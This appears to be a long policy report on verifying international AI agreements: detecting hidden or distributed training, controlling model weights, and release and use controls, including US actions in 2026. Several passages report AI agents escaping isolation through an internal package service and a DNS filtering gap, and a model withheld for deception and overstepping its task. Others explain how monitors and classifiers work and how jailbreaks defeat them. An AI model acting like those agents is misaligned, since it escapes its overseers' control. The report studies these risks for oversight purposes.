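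In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show much, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

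Electricity records offer a separate way to find data centres, which use almost as much power at night as during the day, unlike most commercial buildings. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That is probably too low, but it suggests there are few enough for inspectors to check. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power, so the records would produce some false leads. Searching for data centres as small as 0.1 MW would be impractical, because the United States alone has millions of businesses that use about that much power.

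A foreign government would need the electricity company's help to see these records, and a site with its own generators would not appear in them. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, so a large military may already have suitable power sources. They also report that the computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW on the chips available in five years.

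The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment for each size, with the effect of concealment on the two smallest inferred from their argument.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If nobody hides the site | If a government hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Could escape detection |
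| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | Would probably escape detection from outside |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | Would probably escape detection from outside |

The estimates for hidden sites are the least certain, because nobody has publicly tested these methods against a government trying to defeat them. Unusual locations such as the seabed are possible, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers them less likely than underground sites or buildings disguised as ordinary industry.

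Koonin's claim is therefore wrong for the largest sites and close to right for those with 1,000 chips or fewer. Whether it holds for a site with 10,000 chips depends on how well the government hides them. This does not clearly make AI harder to detect than biological weapons, since American analysts also made little of the satellite images of Sverdlovsk until émigrés reported the outbreak. Old images of an industrial site might similarly become useful once a tip or a missing shipment of chips gave analysts a reason to look at the site again.

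### Training across many small sites

A government might also spread its chips across smaller sites. Baker and colleagues therefore define the task as ruling out large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

Ordinary training exchanges updates too often to work over slow connections, but newer methods need much less communication. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes and start the next round from the result. Because the copies drift apart between rounds, averaging them loses part of what each has learned.

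Rahman built a simulator to estimate what this would cost under the strictest treaty proposal. That proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. He assumed that every site stayed within that limit and had an ordinary internet connection, and that training could last up to two years.

| Training compute | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute an efficient single-site run would need for an equally good model |
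|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The top row exceeds its target because two full sites can do slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. In the largest run, the developer gets only about a fifth of the expected benefit from its compute, because small sites have limited memory and it has to train a fairly small model on far more data than is efficient. A developer could therefore break a limit of 10^26 FLOP this way and still have a model no better than one trained legally with a quarter of that compute.

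These results go well beyond what anyone has tried. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25. He based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and assumed the developer would have enough good training data. He is confident that scattered training could pass the thresholds but much less sure of the exact costs above 10^26. Covenant-72B did better than his simulator first predicted, so the costs may also turn out lower than he estimates.

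A government could lose less efficiency by using fewer, larger sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days even if they wasted half their computing, and each would be small enough to pass for an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar network of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more than a single site.

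The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Rahman and drew up the treaty proposal, has since extended the proposal's registration rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. It argues technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and somebody would almost certainly report them.

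That is persuasive for a run of 10^26 FLOP. For 10^25, five times Rahman's 34 sites would be only 170, which a small, trusted team might be able to maintain. Chip tracking has the same weakness at that level. Rahman considers it one of the best countermeasures, since scattered training needs more hardware than training at a single site. But 34 sites with 16 chips each have only 544 chips, or about 0.003% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, and no registry is likely to be complete enough to reveal a gap that small. The run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 75,000 chips, and investigators would be much more likely to notice that many missing from their records.

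An inspector who found one of the sites would see a small room with 16 chips and would still have to show that it belonged to a network. Rahman expects the site's internet traffic to be encrypted and no heavier than a household's, so it probably wouldn't help. Purchase records might connect the sites, and so might a technician who had worked at several of them.

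## Holding, copying and transferring a trained model

Once training ends, a developer no longer needs a cluster to store the model. A model with 400 billion weights, saved as an 800-gigabyte file, fits on a single hard drive. Copying it takes 16 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, or about 18 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

A search for chips, power and cooling equipment would miss a trained model stored on a hidden drive. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing, so most of their methods would miss it too. An insider might still report a hidden copy, but one person with the right access can make it alone, so very few people may know about it.

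### Destroying a stock

Existing stocks posed a similar problem for the Biological Weapons Convention. Article II gave the first member states nine months to destroy their agents and weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, but it didn't provide for anyone to monitor compliance.

Two American cases show that a government could honestly declare what it holds and still be wrong. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that CIA officials had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite President Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. In 2014 workers clearing a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. By then only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have the virus, and tests showed that it could still grow in samples from two of the vials.

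Model weights are harder to control than a pathogen culture in most respects. A frozen sample needs a working freezer, and growing it into a useful quantity takes skilled staff and time, whereas a copied file is already complete. Inspectors can identify a pathogen by its genetic sequence, but an encrypted model looks like random data, as other encrypted files do. Even without encryption, changing one weight would change the file's hash, so inspectors would have to compare the weights directly or test how the model behaves.

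### What inspectors can confirm

Inspectors can confirm that a particular drive no longer contains the weights, most simply by shredding it. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a test that leaves the device intact. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, and the device has to send it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else. The inspector has to know the true size of the memory and make sure no other device is helping.

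A developer can also prepare for deletion by letting the weights leave the chips only in encrypted form. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy useless, so inspectors have to check only the few devices that held the key, not the drives that store the copies. This fails if anyone saved the key or an unencrypted copy, and it depends on the kind of chip security that Baker and colleagues consider too weak at present.

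Neither method shows that no other copy exists. Only a complete history of the model would be good evidence of that. If inspectors monitored a site from the first step of training and nothing could leave it, then destroying every drive there would destroy every copy. Any gap in the record weakens the conclusion. If inspectors are 99% sure, for each day, that no copy left the site, and the days are independent, then their confidence that no copy left in 180 days is 0.99^180, or about 16%. To reach 98% over the same period, they would need to be 99.99% sure about each day.

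| Claim | Best evidence | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| This drive no longer contains the weights | Shredding it, or a full overwrite that inspectors check | Other drives have copies |
| No copy has left this site since a certain date | Continuous control of cables, drives and people | Someone made a copy earlier, or got one past the controls |
| This site is not running the model | Chips that stay switched off, or checks on a sample of the work | The site is storing the model |
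| No copy exists anywhere | A complete record since training began | The record has a gap |

A model trained before the agreement has no such record. UN inspectors also lacked one for Iraq's biological weapons, so they could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed them. A ban on holding models is therefore most credible when inspectors have also monitored their training, and it would be weakest for the dozens of large models that already exist.

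### Keeping the weights in one place

Scher and Thiergart point out that many rules on running a model require inspectors to know about every running copy, which is difficult. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and monitor that site closely. Inspectors can check locks, cables and access lists without seeing the weights.

The security needed to protect a model's weights depends on who is trying to steal them. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to resist the most capable states, and Nevo and colleagues concluded that developers would need years of further investment to reach it. A treaty between rival states would need that level, because each government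 would want the other's best model.

A fairly simple precaution is to limit how much data can leave the site. If a research site may send out one gigabyte a day, smuggling out an 800-gigabyte model would take more than two years. A site that serves customers needs a much higher limit. If it runs 10,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token is about four bytes of text, it sends out 80 megabytes a second. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would need less than three hours. Weights are therefore easier to protect while the developer uses the model only for research, and a holding rule might reasonably require stricter isolation at that stage.

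### What it takes to run a copy

To run a stored model, someone must load it into the memory of suitable chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so dividing the file size in gigabytes by 80 gives the minimum number of H100s needed. Engineers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. The larger model in the table is the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026.

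| Number of weights | Bytes per weight | File size | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 2 | 800 GB | 10 |
| 400 billion | 0.5 | 200 GB | 3 |
| 2.8 trillion | 2 | 5.6 TB | 70 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 18 |

A running model needs somewhat more memory because it also stores the text it is working on, but the smaller model would still fit in a cluster of 16 chips, which even the strictest treaty proposal would not require anyone to register. Either model would fit in one of the isolated groups of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest as a barrier to training.

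Running a model at scale is more visible, because the chips need power and cooling and customers know the service exists. But a model can do serious work without customers. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, the group would need 500 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second, or 5,000 chips if each chip produced only 200 with a larger model. A building with 500 chips would probably pass for an ordinary business. One with 5,000 would use about 5 megawatts, and nobody has shown how well satellite searches work for sites in that range.

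### Dangers before release

A developer that does not release its model can still lose control of what the model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

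The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds detail on the attack on Hugging Face that month, which came mostly from an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. They also reached the internet through that service. It became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

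OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, so that detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

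On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

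OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. The pause ended on 1 October, after the company had added two independent barriers.

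During such a pause, an inspector with a power meter might have confirmed that large-scale training had stopped, but the meter would not have shown where the weights were. The September delay also matters for theft, since anyone with access to the weights and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied an 800-gigabyte model in 11 minutes. Nothing suggests that this agent tried to take any weights, and moving them through the gap it found would have been slow.

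That same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to debut in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Jain added that development should be safe whether a model is inside the company or with users.

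A rule on release would have had its full effect at that point, since no outsider would get the model. The company could still keep the weights, study them or use the model to help train another. It may have good reason to, because researchers who want to understand deception need a model that deceives. A holding rule would have to specify when such research justifies keeping the weights and how they must be guarded, much as the Biological Weapons Convention allows small amounts of a pathogen for protective work.

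### Who reviews internal use

By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model could move from research to staff use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The move to staff use is a large step because the model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code.

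Before that step, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. They also replay records of real programming work to see how it would act. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI monitors everything it produces, watching especially for attempts to send data outside. A separate system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

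These reviews are fairly thorough as written, and the cancelled release suggests that they can change a commercial decision. But the company chooses the tests, judges the results and decides when to resume. OpenAI says it is still working towards rigorous safety cases. The law may also cover fewer models than the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models under the EU's AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its internal Preparedness Framework does not. A small model with a dangerous ability could therefore fall under the company's voluntary rules alone.

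### How a capability spreads

Someone who steals a trained model's file gets everything in it. The victim still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it can't get the stolen copy back.

A rival can gain part of a model's ability without its weights by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training run. This is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could be very useful in post-training, where examples of good reasoning matter more than quantity.

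OpenAI looks for customers who seem to be distilling its models, partly by comparing activity across accounts. A developer can do this only for models it serves to customers. But if only the developer can use a model, outsiders can't distill it, though they could still steal it.

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete form of transfer. A ban on holding the weights would then have to reach everyone who had downloaded them, and nobody has a reliable list of those people. Other controls, such as safeguards on what a model will answer, work much better while the developer still runs the only copies.

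### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its combined index of capabilities. In October 2026, it estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

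Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured a gap that peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later shrank to between two and three and a half months.

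A ban on holding a dangerous capability might therefore last only a few months if developers elsewhere keep publishing weights. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. With a lag of three to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between December 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is rough because an average lag may not hold for one ability. Negotiators would probably need longer than the lag to agree on a treaty.

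Raschka measured this lag against closed models on the market, so open-weight models are further behind the best models that developers hold internally.

Even a short delay can be useful. OpenAI argues that network defenders have a brief advantage before strong offensive abilities become widely available, and governments could use it to fix old software. But some of those abilities have already spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used Firefox's published security fixes to build working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

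The delay depends on policy as well as technology. If governments stopped developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, a ban on holding could last longer. China's policy matters most because its developers publish the best open-weight models.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

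The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. That is sensible, since a licence requirement can't remove copies that people around the world have already downloaded. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. If officials applied that process to the weights of restricted models, they could delay or block a release while the developer still held the only copies.

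The draft is a rule on transfer, like Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids parties to pass weapons to anyone else. It would let Chinese developers keep training and holding the same models at home. Its exception for programming interfaces also leaves distillation possible, because a foreign company could collect a restricted model's answers and train its own model on them.

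### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If a model never acquires a dangerous ability, nobody has to guard or delete the model. Developers can try to prevent a model from acquiring one by removing the relevant texts from its training data. They use a program to flag, for example, papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and train the model on the rest.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models had much less knowledge of topics related to biological weapons and performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

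That result is strong against a casual user but weaker against a government, because the longest of these attacks took only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6PD formula, which one H100 could do in roughly nine hours. A state with a thousand chips and the right texts could train for far longer, and the experiment doesn't show how long the resistance would last.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though all of them were small by 2026 standards.

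Filtering has an advantage for inspectors because the data exist before the model does. A developer could load its training data into a trusted cluster, where the inspectors' own program would search for forbidden material. The inspectors could then re-run parts of the training to confirm that the model came from those data. This would fit existing proposals for checking a declared run, but it would not affect a hidden run or any model trained earlier.

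A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A developer could also restore the missing knowledge by training the model on an unfiltered model's answers.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out much of the literature on enhancing viruses and still have a model that is useful to most customers. Software flaws are part of ordinary programming, and a model that had never learned about them would be bad at fixing them. The OpenAI incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026 that led to a pause in training all involved agents getting around computer security, and filtering would have done little to prevent them.

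## Controlling release and use instead

Secret training is hard to detect and copied weights are hard to destroy, so governments could concentrate on what people do with AI models. Much of the law already works this way: it punishes fraud and burglary but mostly lets people own the tools used for them.

### The case for use-stage rules

A use-stage rule can prohibit the harm directly. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime in most countries whatever software the intruder used, so a court doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train the model. Dual use is also less of a problem at this stage. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders or attackers, but once someone has used it to steal patient records, that person's purpose is fairly clear.

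Police, courts and regulators already exist to enforce rules on use. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) call for rules on development in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but they accept that rules on use act closest to the harm and that many harmful uses are already illegal.

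These rules also leave research unrestricted. Koonin argues that nuclear restraint required most states to give up only a weapon, whereas limits on AI development would require them to give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and more accurate weather forecasts. Doctors, farmers and programmers would have reasons to object, so he doubts any government could keep such limits for long. A ban on one harmful use would have far fewer opponents.

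A government can also set conditions for any company that sells to its citizens, wherever the company trained its model, without having to search foreign data centres. The rules don't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, because an attack is the same crime whether the model is small or large. If regulators block a service by mistake, they can restore it within weeks.

### Koonin's programme

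Koonin wants more than rules on use, but he thinks one of the most popular proposals, a compulsory safety test before release, is unlikely to work because the risks are too varied and the technology changes too fast. He prefers something like bank supervision, in which officials stay in regular contact with developers, read their test results and incident reports in confidence, and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis.

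Banks accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer needs none of these and could move abroad or publish its weights, so supervisors would have less leverage over it. Koonin also warns that record-keeping duties can turn into paperwork that achieves little.

He would put more effort into defence: protecting power grids and other vital systems, learning to detect and counter hostile AI, and guarding American models against theft. The June executive order includes one such measure, a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. Defence works even against attackers whom no rule reaches. But it takes time, and it suits software better than biology, since people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

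Koonin also wants the United States to stay at the frontier of AI and to spend public money on interpretability research, which tries to learn what a model knows by examining its internal workings. He would seek narrow international agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems.

Narrow agreements would probably attract more support than a general treaty, because states would give up little that is useful. But they may not be easier to verify. By Koonin's own argument, a state training a model to design pathogens looks from outside like any other developer. Outsiders have something to check only when someone starts turning the design into a physical pathogen, for instance by ordering the DNA.

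### How the controls work

Governments and companies have several ways to control release and use, and each depends on different evidence.

| Control | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | The model's behaviour in selected tests | Abilities the testers fail to find; models nobody submits |
| Access for vetted users | Which organisations have the model | A dishonest employee of a trusted partner; anyone with stolen weights |
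| Customer identification | Names, payments and locations | False or borrowed identities |
| Monitoring of requests | Questions, answers and patterns in an account | Work split among many accounts; models on private computers |
| Refusal safeguards | The conversation with the user | Users who disguise their purpose; copies retrained to comply |
| Liability | Harm that has happened, and records a court can demand | Harm nobody can trace; defendants abroad or without money |
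| DNA synthesis screening | The sequence ordered and the customer | Suppliers that don't screen; people who make their own DNA |

Checks before release are only as strong as the body that runs them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

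More staff would not solve every problem. According to an analysis in Just Security, drug regulators test a compound with a known formula, while a model's behaviour depends on later training, what users type and the other systems it connects to.

Developers can limit the risk by giving different customers different versions of the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the public Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

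OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains how such safeguards work together. OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with attacks. As the model writes an answer, programs called classifiers check it for signs of misuse, and in serious cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation. If the larger model judges the answer forbidden, the user never sees it. Suspicious activity can also lead to a review of the account, because a security tester and a criminal may ask the same question but usually have different histories.

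One classifier would not be enough, because attacks are so rare that most of its alarms would be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gets 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are real attempts at an attack. A classifier that catches 99 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will raise about 500,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. If a second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95 of the real ones, about one in 54 is real. Human reviewers can make some use of the alarms that remain, though most of the customers they investigate will still be innocent.

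Users can also look for "jailbreaks", ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin against them. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak only unlocks some of those. This also means more refusals for honest users. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

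Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard that stops 99% of them. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Developers therefore need to identify users who keep trying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, even though this harms its relations with customers. A banned user can still return under another name. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese developers suggest that a well-funded group can do this on a large scale.

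Liability gives AI developers a reason to prevent harm because they may have to pay damages. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop to the other duties in the proposal it examines. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay more than that, so liability gives it no more financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a $10 billion one.

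### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that build it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and checks suspicious customers before shipping. It doesn't need to know whether the customer used AI. Unlike any safeguard inside a model, screening therefore works equally well against someone who used a commercial service, a stolen model or an open-weight model at home.

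Koonin considers this a template for narrow agreements, because few people have a legitimate need for the dangerous sequences and the suppliers are a bottleneck. But he thinks AI is weakening it, because models can help design new sequences that existing databases might not recognise. A protein can keep its function even when much of its sequence changes, so screening companies would have to predict what a sequence does instead of looking for a close match.

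A customer can also split an order among several suppliers, so that none of them sees the whole sequence, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. Universal screening would need rules for the machines and a way for suppliers to compare suspicious orders. Leading AI executives have signed an open letter calling for stricter regulation of DNA sequences, though Koonin notes that the letter does not address whether biosecurity rules should also apply to AI companies.

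### What the US government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The June executive order followed, calling for classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

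Ten days later the government used a compulsory power anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The directive also covered the company's own foreign employees, so it partly restricted internal use.

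Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It says the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

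The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable returned on 1 July. The episode shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the government can tell which models to stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but without the government's reasons, outsiders cannot judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm.

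On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios called it the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied and opened a preview to about 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

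The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress. After the action against Anthropic, a company could hardly treat a request as optional. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could secretly favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model.

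He argues convincingly that companies faced pressure, but two cases don't establish how the system will treat the next one. An ordinary licence also comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

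### The bills before Congress

On 23 July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Both bills would let the government act, in different ways, against risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

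| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What could the government stop? | Development or deployment | Release or use |
| Who would decide? | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Who would evaluate developers? | Licensed organisations | Evaluators who register but need no licence |
| What would happen to state laws on frontier AI? | Federal law would override many of them | The same, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

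The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) states in its opening lines that federal oversight would cover development as well as deployment. The details of the act come from summaries by BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Under the other draft, as described in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

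*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft for making the court decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it available. Hashim also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. But Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and failures of containment. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

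Involving a court would make the government give reasons, which Anthropic says it did not get in June, but it could also cause delay. A late order still helps with a hosted model, because the company can switch the service off, but an order that arrives even a day after a developer publishes the weights achieves almost nothing. Conner's suggestion of a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review, would address both the lack of reasons and the delay better than either side's preferred approach alone.

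Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would also let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. The draft adds a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

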